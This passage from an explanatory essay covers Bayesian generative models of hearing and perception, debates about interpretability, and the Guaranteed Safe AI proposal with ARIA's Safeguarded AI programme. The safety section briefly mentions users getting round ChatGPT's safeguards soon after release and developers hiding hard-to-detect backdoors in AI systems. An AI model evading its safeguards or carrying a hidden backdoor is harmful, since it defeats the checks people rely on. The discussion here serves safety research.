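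Finally, it compares the scenes. A scene with two sources has more variables than a scene with one, so comparing their best-fitting points would be like comparing a length with an area. The algorithm instead estimates the total probability of each hypothesis H, summed over all the slightly different pitches and timings that it allows:

p(H, X) = ∫ p(S) p(X | S) dS

Adding a source spreads the prior over more possibilities, so it raises this total only if the scene then fits the sound clearly better. The process repeats for the next stretch of sound, starting from the two most probable scenes.

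In many laboratory experiments, listeners choose between answers the experimenter has described, such as "one sound" or "two sounds". For most of these experiments, Cusimano and colleagues skipped the proposals, wrote down a scene for each answer, and ran only the last two steps.

The model does well on the four tests from the previous section. Its state and rules are readable, and anyone can edit a scene by changing a variable and rendering it again. Readers can also follow much of the inference, because the rejected scenes come with estimated probabilities. But nobody can easily tell why the network proposed one event and missed another.

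### One stream or two

The best-known test of how people group tones repeats the pattern A, B, A, pause. If the two tones are close in pitch, people hear one stream with a galloping rhythm. If the tones are far apart and fast, people hear two streams, each with an even beat. In between, perception is bistable, meaning that it can switch between one stream and two while the sound stays the same. *Mental imagery modulates bistable perception in a modality-specific manner*, for example, used A tones of 400 Hz with B tones of 434 Hz to promote one stream, 900 Hz to promote two, and 599.3 Hz, a gap of seven semitones, for an ambiguous sequence.

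In a generative model, the two percepts are two scenes. Either one source emits all the tones, or one source emits the A tones and another the B tones. The natural measure is the log odds,

log odds = log [ p(two sources | X) / p(one source | X) ]

which is positive when two sources are more probable, negative when one is, and zero when they are equally probable.

The full calculation takes hours of computing, but a smaller model shows how it works. *Perceptual clustering in auditory streaming* (Larigaldie, Yates and Beierholm, 2025) presents a Bayesian model that takes a list of tones as input and assumes that a physical source needs time to change its pitch. A jump of Δf across a silence of Δt therefore lowers the log probability of a single source by r²/2, where r = Δf / (σΔt) and σ sets how quickly pitch can change. The prior favours few streams. A new tone joins a stream of k tones with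 probability proportional to k, and starts a new stream with probability proportional to a constant α, which the paper sets to 1.44.

Under the one-stream scene, each triplet contains two jumps, from A to B and back, so it costs r². Under the two-stream scene there are no jumps, since every A follows an A and every B follows a B. The log odds after n triplets are then

log [ α (2n − 1)! (n − 1)! / (3n − 1)! ] + n r² − c

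The first term comes from the prior, and c is a penalty applied once, to the first tone of the new stream, because that tone's pitch is hard to predict. Suppose c is 5 and r² is 3 for a wide pitch gap. Halving the gap reduces r² to 0.75.

| Triplets heard | Prior term | Log odds, wide gap | Log odds, narrow gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.3 | −2.3 | −4.6 |
| 2 | −2.6 | −1.6 | −6.1 |
| 4 | −6.8 | 0.2 | −8.8 |
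| 8 | −14.8 | 4.2 | −13.8 |

With the wide gap, one stream is about ten times as probable as two after one triplet, the two scenes are almost equally probable after four, and two streams are about 65 times as probable as one after eight. Perception should therefore switch from one stream to two at around the fourth triplet. With the narrow gap it should never switch, because each new triplet adds 0.75 in favour of two streams while the prior subtracts about 2. Doubling the silences between the tones would have the same effect as halving the gap, which is why slow sequences are heard as one stream.

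People show both patterns. They hear two streams more often when the gap is wide or the tempo is fast, and when the sequence has gone on longer, an effect known as build-up.

Cusimano and colleagues obtained these effects from sound. They generated 30 sequences of four triplets, with B between 1 and 12 semitones above an A of 1,000 Hz and tone onsets 67 to 150 milliseconds apart. The log odds rose with the pitch gap and the tempo. They were near zero in a region that overlapped, but did not exactly match, the region where people's perception is bistable. In a separate test with one to six triplets, the log odds moved towards two sources as triplets accumulated. At a gap of four semitones, the model became ambiguous after several repetitions, but people's perception did not.

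The log odds are better for ranking sounds than for predicting what share of the time people hear each version. Cusimano and colleagues marked as "bistable" every sequence with log odds between −15 and 15. If these are natural logarithms, 15 corresponds to odds of about three million to one, at which an ideal observer would hardly ever switch. The model also has no process for switching between percepts. *Predicting Perceptual Boundaries in Auditory Streaming using Delay Differential Equations* (2025) models the same regions by simulating populations of neurons and classifying their activity as one stream, two streams or bistable. This describes a possible mechanism, whereas a Bayesian model explains why either percept would be a sensible conclusion about the world.

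### A dozen illusions from one set of assumptions

The test covered more than tone sequences. Cusimano and colleagues listed well-known illusions at the start of the project and simulated the experiment behind each one.

In the continuity illusion, a tone stops when a burst of noise begins and resumes when the noise ends. People hear the tone continue through the noise if the noise is loud enough to have hidden it. The model compares a scene with one long whistle to a scene with several short ones. If the noise would have masked the tone, both scenes produce nearly the same cochleagram, and the model selects the simpler one. A classic experiment used noise with a gap in its energy around 1,000 Hz. Because the noise no longer covered a tone at that frequency, the tone had to be much quieter for people to hear it as continuous and for the model to infer that it was.

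Another illusion depends on how abruptly a soft noise becomes louder. People hear the soft noise continue behind a separate burst if the change takes a millisecond, but they hear one noise that changes if it takes a quarter of a second. The model infers two sources in the first case and one in the second, as expected from its assumption that events start abruptly and amplitudes otherwise vary smoothly.

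Some illusions put two cues in conflict. If a 500 Hz tone starts together with a synthetic vowel, people hear it as part of the vowel, which changes from "i" as in "bit" towards "e". If the tone starts 240 milliseconds earlier, people hear it as a separate sound, and the vowel sounds as it does without the tone. The model's inferred vowels shift in the same way. Textbooks explain such cases with separate rules, such as "sounds that start together belong together" and "tones at multiples of one frequency belong together". In the model, both rules follow from a single description of how sources make sound, and the probabilities determine how much each rule matters.

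The model matched human listeners less closely on illusions that require fine pitch resolution. When one component of a harmonic sound is slightly out of tune, people hear it as a separate tone. The model also separated it, but only with larger mistunings than expert listeners need. Cusimano and colleagues report leaving two known illusions off their list. They dropped one because it seemed too subtle to replicate, and the other, in which repetition makes a hidden sound stand out, because the model cannot represent a source that repeats itself.

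### Removing one assumption at a time

Since each assumption has its own place in the model, researchers can alter one and rerun every experiment. Cusimano and colleagues call such a change a lesion, by analogy with damage to a brain. They scored each version by its dissimilarity to people:

dissimilarity = (1 − r) / (1 − r₀)

In this formula, r is the correlation between the model's results and people's, and r₀ is the correlation for a trivial "model" that returns the original sound as a single source. A perfect match scores 0, and a version that does no better than the trivial one scores 1.

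One lesion gave all sources of a type the same settings, so the model could no longer distinguish steady sources from variable ones. This made the match significantly worse (p < 0.01), damaging grouping by shared pitch movement and the effects of surrounding tones. Another lesion kept the variation between sources but used uniform priors on how curves vary in place of the fitted ones. This did not make the match significantly worse (p = 0.30). The match seems to depend on allowing sources to differ from one another, and much less on how common each kind of source is in recordings. However, a p-value of 0.30 does not prove that the fitted priors are useless, and the illusions are mostly simple synthetic sounds, for which natural statistics may matter less.

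Two other lesions had more specific effects. In the full model, harmonic sources tend to have smoother spectra than noises. Swapping these assumptions made the model fail on two illusions in which people fill in a masked part of a spectrum.

The last lesion showed that a person can understand every assumption in a model and still need an experiment to find out what the model does. It removed a term that allows amplitude or pitch to jump between events while staying smooth within each one. Cusimano and colleagues had added the term for sources like a panting dog, which is quieter on the in-breath. Without it, the model favoured two streams for the A-B-A sequences even where people hear one. This makes sense in hindsight, because a galloping stream also changes abruptly from one event to the next, but few readers would have predicted it from the equations.

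### Comparison with separation networks

Cusimano and colleagues ran the same illusions on six published neural networks for source separation, which estimate each original waveform from a mixture. Some had learned to separate two speakers, one to split music into drums, bass, vocals and the rest, and others to separate sounds of any kind. The networks' output does not directly show how many sources were found or what they are like, so the researchers rendered the sounds that would correspond to each possible answer and counted the closest match to a network's output as its answer.

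All six networks were less similar to people than the generative model was (p < 0.01 for each). The model's access to the experimenters' list of possible answers could have caused part of the gap. In a fairer comparison, the researchers ran the full search without that list and scored the rendered sounds the same way they had scored the networks' output. The generative model still matched people better than every network did (p < 0.01 for each).

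Cusimano and colleagues also tested whether the networks had failed because they had learned from the wrong sounds. They trained sixteen more networks on samples from the generative model itself and kept the one that behaved most like people, which had been trained on about 420 hours of mixtures. This network still matched human behavior less well than the generative model did (p < 0.01), so exposure to the right kinds of sound was not enough.

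Cusimano and colleagues acknowledge an important weakness in this comparison. Engineers built the six networks to separate recordings cleanly, not to model perception or copy the ear's filtering. There is no particular reason to expect a network built to separate two speakers to group a galloping tone sequence as a person would. They chose these networks because few other working models accept real sound, and they acknowledge that a different network might do better. Training a network on the model's samples addresses the difference in data but not the difference in task, since that network also learned to output waveforms rather than probabilities of scenes. The results show that good separation does not guarantee human-like grouping, but they leave open whether a learned model could achieve it.

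### Everyday sounds

Illusions are deliberately simple, but a theory of hearing should also work on ordinary recordings. Cusimano and colleagues ran the model on 50 two-second clips in which several everyday sounds overlap, such as a stream, a scream and something tearing. They left out speech because they knew the model could not represent its changing spectra. Their project page, *Bayesian auditory scene synthesis*, lets visitors listen to the sources the model inferred.

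In the first experiment, 64 participants heard a mixture and then chose which of two sounds had been part of it. They were right 82% to 87% of the time (95% confidence interval) when both options were original recordings, and 77% to 82% of the time when both were sources that the model had inferred and rendered. Guessing would give 50%. Most of the inferred sources were therefore recognisable, but the wrong option always came from a different mixture, so a rough imitation might have been enough to get the answer right.

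The second experiment, with 25 participants, tested whether the model divided up the mixture as people do. Participants saw a grid with the inferred sources along one side and the original recordings along the other, and ticked every pair that matched. A recording counted as missed if it had no ticks and as split if it had several. If an inferred source had several ticks, the model had merged different recordings. One-to-one matches were more common than expected by chance, while missed and split recordings were less common (p < 0.001 in each case). The model merged between 11% and 19% of recordings with others.

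These figures describe the model's better results. Before the second experiment, Cusimano and colleagues removed 20 of 124 inferred sources and 8 of 140 recordings because too few people had recognised them in the first. They also used the original recordings to represent what people hear in the mixture, which nobody can observe directly.

### Failures that name a missing assumption

A readable model differs most from an opaque one in its mistakes on everyday sounds. Someone writing on a chalkboard produces short taps and longer scrapes. People hear one thing, but the model inferred two sources, one for the taps and one for the scraping. Its written structure gives each source one type and makes it emit similar events, so no source can both tap and scrape.

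Cusimano and colleagues call this "rich falsification". The theory can fail on any recording, and its parts have meanings, so a failure often points to a particular assumption, whereas an ordinary falsification shows only that a theory is wrong somewhere. Their other examples fit the same pattern.

| Recording | What the model inferred | What it lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Chalk on a board | Taps and scrapes from separate sources | Sources that make more than one type of sound |
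| A flute note | Breath and tone from separate sources | The same, with both sounds at once |
| A struck bell | High and low components from separate sources | Spectra whose parts fade at different rates |
| A plucked violin, then a clarinet | One source | Spectra detailed enough to tell instruments apart |
| Running water and tooth brushing | One noise | The statistics that distinguish textures |
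| Rain | A harmonic sound | Input fine enough to show whether a sound is periodic |

Knowing what a model lacks also suggests how to repair it. For the chalk, Cusimano and colleagues propose adding composite sources, in which the timing of one component, such as the tap, affects the timing of another, such as the scrape. The rest of the model could stay the same. If a separation network made the same mistake, its builders would have to guess which of many hours of training data to alter. Cusimano had already called for composite sources in response to the model's failures in a 2022 thesis, also called *Listening with generative models*, along with a better representation of periodicity and richer spectra.

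The diagnosis is a hypothesis until someone builds the repaired model and tests it, and other explanations may also fit. When someone struck a metal pot several times, some blows rang and others thudded, and the model assigned them to different sources. Adding composite sources to the model might fix this. But people may group these sounds because they have learned that they go together, or because they use an internal model of the physics of striking. Cusimano and colleagues leave the question open.

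A failure can also come from the search instead of the theory. The model's explicit probabilities help to tell which, because one can write down the scene people hear, optimize it and compare its probability with that of the scene the search found. If the scene people hear is more probable, the search missed it, and if it is less probable, the model's assumptions are at fault. The chalk example doesn't need this check, because the model cannot represent a composite source.

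### Coarse input and a costly search

Most of the limits that Cusimano and colleagues report come from compromises that made inference feasible. A source's spectrum cannot change over time, which rules out speech. The cochleagram blurs fine differences in pitch and timing, which probably explains the weak results on mistuned tones and the model's treatment of rain as a harmonic sound. The model also processes a whole clip at once with no memory limit, whereas people weigh evidence within a shorter window.

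The search fails in several ways. The network sometimes proposes the wrong type of event, and later steps cannot always recover. Optimization can get stuck, for example on a pitch an octave too high. The algorithm may discard a scene that later evidence would have supported. Each of the hundreds of candidate scenes takes between two minutes and an hour on a graphics processor, so one sound can require tens or hundreds of processor hours. Cusimano and colleagues published their code as *bass*, but they describe it as a reference that explains the logic, not a package that others can simply run.

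Cusimano and colleagues present the generative model as an explanation at Marr's computational level. They treat the search algorithm as a tool for testing the model, not as an account of the brain. This division is reasonable, but the experiments test the model and the search together, so a good match to people supports the model only if the search found roughly the right answer. The division also leaves open how a brain could draw similar conclusions in a fraction of a second. The researchers are counting on better inference methods, and they expect that future versions could learn some of the priors from data.

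### Hearing models since 2024

Later work has weakened the case that only a generative model can account for human hearing, although none of it reproduces the full set of illusions. The model of Larigaldie and colleagues explains tone sequences with far fewer parameters and can handle any number of streams, but it cannot take a recording as input. *Correlation detection as a stimulus computable account for audiovisual perception* presents a model that works from raw pixels and audio samples. Its simple units detect when sight and sound vary together, and its simulations of 69 experiments on people, rats and monkeys reached average correlations above 0.97 with observed behaviour. It has no renderer and infers no scene, so a model can work from raw stimuli and closely match behaviour without being generative. However, it addresses how sight and sound combine, not how a mixture of sounds divides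 into sources.

The 2024 model lacks attention and analyses every source in the same way. McDermott said in MIT's *How the brain handles the “cocktail party problem”* that none of the group's earlier models could be cued to one sound among several and respond to that sound. In *Optimized feature gains explain and predict successes and failures*, Griffith, Hess and McDermott (2026) trained a neural network to recognise the words of a chosen talker, which it does by amplifying features of that talker's voice. The network behaves much like people in many conditions, although it was not trained to imitate them. A learned network can therefore match human listening well when its task resembles the one people face, which supports the suspicion that separation was the wrong task for the networks in the 2024 comparison. Engineers have also begun to build networks around separate sound objects, as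 in *DeepASA* (2025), which aims to identify, locate and separate sources rather than explain perception.

General-purpose models still respond to auditory illusions differently from people. Kim, Hong and Lee (2026), in *Auditory Illusion Benchmark for Large Audio Language Models*, tested ten models that answer questions about sound, including Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, on ten illusions, including the continuity illusion. They scored each model by the share of its answers that matched what people hear minus the share that matched the physical sound. People score 1 by definition, and the best model averaged 0.455.

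Even that figure may overstate the resemblance. A system that always gave the most common illusory answer, whatever the sound, would score 0.799, so Kim and colleagues also used control sounds that produce no illusion. No model both responded to the illusions much as humans do and answered reliably on the controls. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave the human answer 71% of the time for illusions that draw on musical, linguistic or other expectations, but only 26% of the time for those that arise from acoustics or the ear itself. Rewording the question could change a model's score by as much as 0.6, more than most differences between models.

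Such a shift makes it hard to tell whether an answer reflects how the model processes the sound or how it processes the question. Cusimano and colleagues' model does not have this problem, because it outputs a scene with a probability. But Kim and colleagues did not include a generative model of that kind in their benchmark, so it cannot be used to rank the two approaches.

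## Where does hand specification fall short?

A finer cochleagram and a faster search would probably fix many of the auditory scene model's mistakes. But these improvements would not show whether listeners' brains rely on the model's priors, whether its "source" variable stands for what people hear as a source, or whether anyone could still understand such a model if it covered everything in a busy street.

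### Two observers who give the same answers

Suppose a dot flashes on a screen and an observer points to where it was. Its true position is s, measured from the middle of the screen. The observer's visual system receives only a noisy measurement m, which is s plus a random error with standard deviation (SD) σ. The observer expects most dots to appear near the middle, so the prior is a bell curve centred on zero, with SD σₚ. Bayes' rule gives

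log p(s | m) = constant − s² / (2σₚ²) − (m − s)² / (2σ²)

The s² term penalises positions far from the middle, and the last term penalises positions far from the measurement. The best estimate is the s with the highest total. Setting the slope to zero gives

estimate = w × m, where w = σₚ² / (σₚ² + σ²)

The weight w is the prior variance divided by the sum of the prior variance and the noise variance. When vision is precise, w is close to one and the observer relies mostly on the measurement. As vision gets worse, w shrinks and the estimate moves towards the prior mean.

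Over many flashes at the same place, the measurements average s, so the estimates average w × s, with an SD of w × σ. An unsteady hand adds response noise with SD τ, so the SD of the answers is √(w²σ² + τ²). Here are two observers who differ in all three settings:

| | Observer A | Observer B |
|---|---|---|
| Prior SD | 2 | 4 |
| Sensory noise SD | 1 | 2 |
| Response noise SD | 1.386 | 0 |
| Weight w | 4/5 = 0.8 | 16/20 = 0.8 |
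| Mean answer | 0.8s | 0.8s |
| SD of answers | √(0.64 + 1.92) = 1.6 | √2.56 = 1.6 |

Observer A expects dots to be near the middle, sees well and has an unsteady hand. Observer B expects dots to be widely scattered, sees poorly and has a perfectly steady hand. Their answers have the same mean and SD at every position, and for Gaussian noise those two numbers determine the distribution. More trials of the same kind would therefore not distinguish A from B.

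The problem extends beyond this pair. Any observer whose prior SD is twice the sensory noise has a weight of 0.8, and response noise can account for the remaining spread in the answers, so the same answers fit every prior SD up to 4. A researcher could write down a readable model with any of these priors, and the pointing data would support them all equally.

The experimenter can settle it by flashing two dots and asking which was further to the right. Response noise hardly matters when the answer is a key press, and the prior doesn't matter because it shrinks both measurements by the same factor. For dots 2 units apart, A would be right 92% of the time and B 76%. The experimenter could calculate the sensory noise from this accuracy, and then the prior from the known weight of 0.8. Measuring the response noise directly, by asking people to point to a dot that stays visible, would also work.

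The experimenter could also change the sensory noise, for instance by flashing the dot more briefly. If the noise doubles, w falls to 0.5 for both observers, so their mean answers still agree, but the SD of the answers is now 1.71 for A and 2 for B. Quadrupling the noise would not help, because both observers would then answer with a mean of 0.2s and an SD of 1.6. Calculating these values before the experiment would help the experimenter choose a noise level that distinguishes the observers.

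In *A Framework for Testing Identifiability of Bayesian Models of Perception*, Acerbi, Ma and Vijayakumar (2014) developed a general method for finding which Bayesian observers a planned experiment could not distinguish, by comparing the responses each would give. They found that some designs for a time-estimation task separated the candidates much better than others. For judgements of speed, where people seem to expect slow movement, the recovered priors were fairly robust. The difficulty of distinguishing observers therefore depends on the task, and researchers can check for it in advance.

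### Priors and the cost of errors

A Bayesian observer also needs a loss function, which the dot example leaves out. This function specifies how heavily to penalize errors of different sizes. The usual loss functions all give the same estimate for the dot, because the posterior is a symmetrical bell curve whose mean, median and peak coincide. When the senses measure some stimuli more precisely than others, the estimate depends on the choice of loss function.

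Hahn, Wang and Wei (2026), in *Identifiability of Bayesian models of perception*, worked out what experimenters can recover in this more general case. Their observers estimate a single quantity, such as the angle of a line. The penalty for an error is its size raised to a power p, so p = 2 gives squared error. The Fisher information J(θ) measures how precisely the senses register angle θ.

If the experimenter knows p, the responses reveal both the precision and the prior, provided the noise is small and there are enough trials. In one simulation, 1,000 trials were enough to recover their basic shape. If p is unknown and all trials have the same small amount of noise, the precision is still recoverable but the prior is not. An observer with power p₁ and one prior then behaves just like an observer with power p₂ and this prior:

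prior₂(θ) ∝ prior₁(θ) × J(θ)^((p₂ − p₁)/4)

Suppose an observer has a flat prior and squared-error loss, and J is four times as high for vertical lines as for diagonal ones. A researcher who assumes p = 4 will conclude that the observer considers vertical lines twice as probable as diagonals, since 4^(2/4) = 2. A researcher who assumes p = 8 will conclude that the observer considers them eight times as probable. If the researcher instead assumes that the observer reports the peak of the posterior, for which the formula uses −1 in place of p₂, the inferred ratio is about a third. All three models fit the data as well as the true one.

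Hahn and colleagues proved that testing at two different small noise levels removes this ambiguity for almost all models, even if the experimenter doesn't know either level. Each combination of prior and loss function predicts a different change in people's errors as the noise grows. The result still holds with response noise, which causes trouble for observers A and B because their data come from a single noise level. In simulations, going from one noise level to four could help more than doubling the number of trials would.

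A test of the theory used data that de Gardelle and colleagues collected from people who reproduced the orientation of striped patches. The patches appeared for 20 to 1,000 milliseconds, and shorter exposures presumably meant more sensory noise. With 2,000 trials from one exposure time, the log-likelihoods of the best and worst loss functions usually differed by less than 5, but the difference could exceed 20 when the 2,000 trials came from two very different exposure times.

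The combined data favoured raising the error to a high power, such as p = 8, over the squared error that earlier studies had assumed. They also suggested a nearly uniform prior, which matched the distribution of orientations in the experiment, whereas the precision of people's vision followed the distribution in natural images. Someone who had reasonably copied the prior from natural images would probably have modelled this experiment incorrectly.

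The exceptions to "almost all" include at least one popular model. Researchers who study time intervals often assume that errors grow in proportion to the interval (Weber's law) and that the prior is a bell curve on a logarithmic scale. Hahn and colleagues showed that under these assumptions, the prior and the loss function cannot be separated, however many noise levels are tested. Their simulations suggest that the two could be separated if people first adapted to a different distribution of intervals, such as one with two peaks. Nobody has yet tried this on people for that purpose.

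The theory also covers only continuous, one-dimensional quantities and assumes that the responses come from a Bayesian observer. A sound scene with an unknown number of sources is neither continuous nor one-dimensional. We don't have a comparable guarantee for models of such scenes, so a close match to human judgements is weaker evidence for any particular prior than it may seem.

### The charge of telling just-so stories

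Bowers and Davis (2012) argued in *Bayesian Just-So Stories in Psychology and Neuroscience* that modelers can alter priors, likelihoods and the penalties for errors in so many ways that a Bayesian model can fit almost any result. They wrote that if the data had been different, researchers would have built another Bayesian model and again concluded that people are close to optimal.

They also complained that researchers rarely compare Bayesian models with simpler alternatives. Perception might be what the neuroscientist V. S. Ramachandran called a "bag of tricks", each of which works well enough without approximating Bayesian inference. Such a system would also be good at everyday tasks, so good performance is only weak evidence for the Bayesian account.

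Griffiths, Chater and colleagues (2012), in *How the Bayesians Got Their Beliefs (and What Those Beliefs Actually Are)*, replied that this criticism confuses a framework with a model. Nobody can directly falsify the Bayesian framework, or that of neural networks, but specific Bayesian models make predictions that can fail. They denied that Bayesian models have more adjustable parts than other kinds, since someone building a neural network also chooses an architecture, a learning rule and a training set. They suggested that the choices in Bayesian models attract more criticism because these models are "unusually transparent".

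When reading, people recognise common words faster than rare ones, and recognition time depends roughly on the logarithm of a word's frequency. Neural network models of reading often include this logarithm because it fits the data. In a Bayesian model, a word's frequency supplies its prior probability, which explains why frequency should affect recognition time.

Griffiths and colleagues also disputed the idea of perception as a bag of tricks. When we look at a desk, we judge its depth and tilt together with everything else in the scene. A manuscript that covers part of the desk must be closer than the desk, and the water in a glass may show that the desk is tilted. Independent tricks could easily give contradictory answers, whereas the rules of probability keep the answers consistent. They also pointed to several comparisons with other models, including a test of a visual search model against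 seven non-Bayesian alternatives.

Griffiths and colleagues had said that Bayesian modelling aims to explain behaviour, not to prove that people are optimal. Bowers and Davis objected that a Bayesian analysis has to start by assuming near-optimal behaviour, and that in practice researchers also treat a successful model as evidence of optimality.

The appeal to transparency seems only half successful, because a reader can see which prior a modeler chose but not how many others the modeler tried first. Observers A and B also show that part of the charge is correct, since a single experiment can support quite different priors. But the charge applies to some models less than others. Cusimano and colleagues fitted their priors to recordings instead of listeners' answers and drew up their list of illusions at the start, so they had less room to adjust the model to the results. And where the theory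 of Hahn and colleagues applies, a modeler can now show that the data single out one prior.

### Wishful names

Even if the data determine every number in a model, its variables may not stand for what their names suggest. In *Artificial intelligence meets natural stupidity*, the computer scientist Drew McDermott (1976; not the McDermott who worked on the auditory model) complained that AI researchers gave parts of their programs names such as UNDERSTAND or GOAL, which he called "wishful mnemonics". A programmer who calls a routine UNDERSTAND has assumed what the program was supposed to demonstrate. McDermott recommended calling the routine something like G0034 and seeing whether the programmer could convince anyone that G0034 understands. The phrase returned to discussions of AI in 2025 and 2026, according to Envisioning's glossary entry *Wishful Mnemonics*.

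John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, takes this idea further and argues that logical and probabilistic models are no more interpretable than deep networks. His example is a textbook diagram of a wet pavement. The season affects both the chance of rain and the use of a sprinkler, either of which can make the pavement wet, and a wet pavement is slippery. The labels make the diagram look easy to understand, but the same equations could describe how the season affects bedroom temperature and exercise, how these affect sleep, and how sleep affects work. Replacing the labels with random strings would make the model look opaque without changing its calculations.

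For Wentworth, interpreting a model means finding out what its parts correspond to in the world. Researchers do this when they find a unit in a neural network that responds reliably to trees. A variable that someone has labelled "tree" needs the same investigation, because the label does not show that the variable tracks trees. He even sees an advantage in deep networks, because no one is tempted to think they understand unlabelled units.

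One objection from critics is that a probabilistic model may have too many unlabelled parts to interpret, even if it has far fewer than a neural network. A model that needs five such parts is clearly easier to interpret than a network that needs five thousand for the same task, but the advantage would mean little if the model needed a trillion and the network a quadrillion.

Another objection is that a written model provides more than labels. Suppose researchers took apart a neural network and discovered that it was performing Bayesian inference on a large network of causes. This would be great progress even if they couldn't yet name a single cause, and anyone who builds a Bayesian model directly knows this from the start. Wentworth's supporters might answer that this compares a bare neural network with a probabilistic model plus its inference procedure. As bare diagrams of connected parts,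 the two are more alike. But the builder of a Bayesian model knows the procedure, which is a real advantage.

Some critics thought that the argument conflated two properties of deep learning: the use of neural networks and the use of learning. A neural network could be quite readable if its designer chose the meaning of every unit and set the weights by hand. The opacity comes from learning, so a probabilistic model with learned variables would be opaque too. This supports a distinction between hand-specified and learned models more than one between probabilistic models and neural networks.

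Researchers who work on probabilistic programs also distinguished readable structure from readable names. For instance, a program can learn to describe a series of measurements as a trend plus a repeating cycle. Even if its variables have meaningless names, an analyst can tell from its structure whether the series is periodic. Language models may be able to suggest names for the variables, but by McDermott's standard those names would also be wishful until somebody tested them.

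Wentworth's argument is right about labels, but it seems less damaging to models of perception than to the pavement diagram. Without labels, the rule for the grey patch is luminance = a × b, and because multiplication works in either order, nothing in the rule shows which variable is the reflectance. Some clues come from priors like Murray's, which differ for lighting and reflectance.

A renderer allows a more direct test because it connects the variables to images or sounds. If the pitch variable in the auditory model were called G0034, anyone could raise its value, render the scene again and hear what changed. Most people would find the right name within seconds. The pavement diagram can't be tested this way because it produces only the words "wet" and "slippery", or whatever strings have replaced them.

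This test shows what a variable does in the renderer but not whether the model infers it correctly from a recording. The auditory model's "harmonic source" produces harmonic sounds when rendered, but the model also infers harmonic sources from recordings of rain.

### Programs with millions of parts

The readable models described so far are all small. Wentworth's critics and supporters also argued about whether a model would stay readable if it grew to cover the whole world. Lake and colleagues' 2015 model of handwriting builds each character as a short program of pen strokes, and people can follow it easily. One sceptic imagined extending this approach to everything a person knows. The resulting program might be a billion times as complicated as the handwriting model, because it would have to include facts such as that tyres are usually black and that some Americans frown on wearing white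 after Labor Day, as well as hunches about which inequality to try in a proof.

Nobody would have time to name a billion variables, and many of them might not have names. A great physicist's intuitions about a problem, for example, may not correspond to any words in English. The sceptic said that any model simple enough to interpret would be too simple for an AI with human-level general abilities. Another participant made the stronger claim that any such model is too simple to be useful, but the handwriting model is a counterexample.

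The optimists pointed to large models that people have already written. The Unity game engine simulates physical objects, Pixar's RenderMan simulates light and cameras, and GLEAMviz simulates the global spread of epidemics. Probably no single person understands every part of any of them, but engineers can find, read and correct a particular part, such as the one that handles shadows. Nobody can easily do that in a neural network of similar size. The sceptic did not dispute the comparison, but doubted that either kind of model would be readable at the scale of human-level AI.

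RenderMan is the most relevant example for perception, because it is half of a generative model of vision. It shows that a renderer can be enormous and still readable, presumably because the laws of optics are compact and people wrote each part for a known purpose. But RenderMan has no prior over scenes. It can render a street with pink tyres as easily as one with black tyres, and artists have to decide what the scene contains. A model of perception must also represent which scenes are probable, and there is no reason to expect a compact set of laws for that. Murray's short list of assumptions works for local patterns of light and surface, but it would be hard to write a similar list for everything that might appear in a street.

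If this is right, hand specification is most likely to fail in the prior, while the renderer could remain readable. The prior could instead be learned from data, but the learned variables might be hard to name, and training data alone may not determine them uniquely.

### Explicit world models as a safety measure

Some AI safety researchers want explicit models of the world despite these difficulties, because they want guarantees that testing cannot give. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, proposed that a safe AI system should have three things around it:

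- A world model describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings.
- A safety specification states which effects are acceptable.
- A verifier checks that the system meets the specification, according to the world model, and produces a proof or a bound on the probability of failure.

One argument against relying on tests is that testers can miss things. OpenAI tested ChatGPT for months, and users got round its safeguards within a day of its release. A developer could also hide a backdoor that is cryptographically hard to detect. If a self-driving car covers a million miles without trouble, its failure rate is probably low, but only while conditions stay the same. Other drivers might drive more aggressively once they are used to such cars.

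They compare this with the history of bridges. About a quarter of bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within ten years, and a deeper theory of engineering later cut the rate to less than 0.4% per decade.

A guarantee of this kind needs a world model to specify which actions lead to harm. Without one, a verifier cannot use the rule "never take an action that injures a person." The model only has to cover the effects that matter to the specification, and where its predictions are uncertain, it should cautiously allow for more outcomes than will really occur.

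In an online discussion of the paper by Dalrymple and colleagues, one critic thought that building a world model by hand was "very likely to be totally unworkable", even with vast amounts of help from AI. The critic also thought that caution would not solve the problem. Suppose an AI writes software, and the world model has to determine whether the code contains an undiscovered security flaw. If the model cannot distinguish safe code from dangerous code, it must either let dangerous code through or block everything. To distinguish them, it may need to be nearly as capable as the AI that wrote the code.

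A defender of the proposal replied that the model need not be handmade and only has to predict the variables that matter for safety. Engineers can prove that a bridge will survive an earthquake of a given strength without modeling the climate, and cryptographers can prove a protocol secure, under certain assumptions, without modeling its users. A detailed model of the human body might one day allow similar proofs about whether a new drug is harmful, even if the AI that designed the drug has learned many things that the model leaves out.

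The critic objected that almost anything can affect a safety variable, so predicting that variable may be as hard as predicting everything else. Engineers can already verify bridges and protocols with existing tools, so the proposal is only valuable if a feasible world model could handle important cases that those tools cannot. The defender's drug example may be such a case, but it requires a model of the body that does not exist.

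They also discussed learning the world model from data, and the defender conceded that a network trained to predict the safety variables directly would not be interpretable, and that people might not trust it much without some theoretical guarantee. This is a serious concession because a proof about a system is only as reliable as the world model it uses.

The best-funded attempt to develop these ideas has since changed course. The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government funder, started its Safeguarded AI programme in 2024 with Dalrymple as director. The programme aimed to show that AI could do useful work under mathematical guarantees, and to build agreement that powerful AI should act only through a "gatekeeper" that checks its actions. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained that the programme had cancelled its plan to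 fund a specialised machine-learning team because general-purpose AI models were improving so fast that they would probably acquire most of the necessary skills anyway.

By May 2026, Nora Ammann had become programme director. Ammann's new plan in *Safeguarded AI* moves £18 million from machine learning to tools for writing and checking mathematical models. Ammann considers timely international agreement on gatekeepers less likely than before, and the plan starts with cybersecurity. This is a sensible place to begin because software is much easier to model exactly than a street or a human body. An earlier American programme produced verified software that withstood sustained attacks by testers, including on a manned helicopter. Energy grids, medical devices and scientific models are possible later targets for Ammann's programme, which is due to end in late 2027.

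Under the plan, AI agents would also write most of the models and proofs, and a small, trusted program would check the proofs. People would mainly read the specifications and assumptions, where a mistake could make a valid proof worthless. This partly addresses the worry about size, since nobody has to read a million lines of proof that a reliable checker has accepted. But the assumptions include the world model, and a proof checker cannot verify whether a variable called "pressure" matches the pressure in a real pipe. Ammann therefore wants tools that compare observations with the model while a system is running and warn people when the two don't match.

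## Can a model trained only on data recover the true causes?

Nobody can write down everything that might appear in a street, which is a reason to let training find the variables. But even if a learned model assigns every image exactly the right probability, its latent variables may not be the causes that produced the images.

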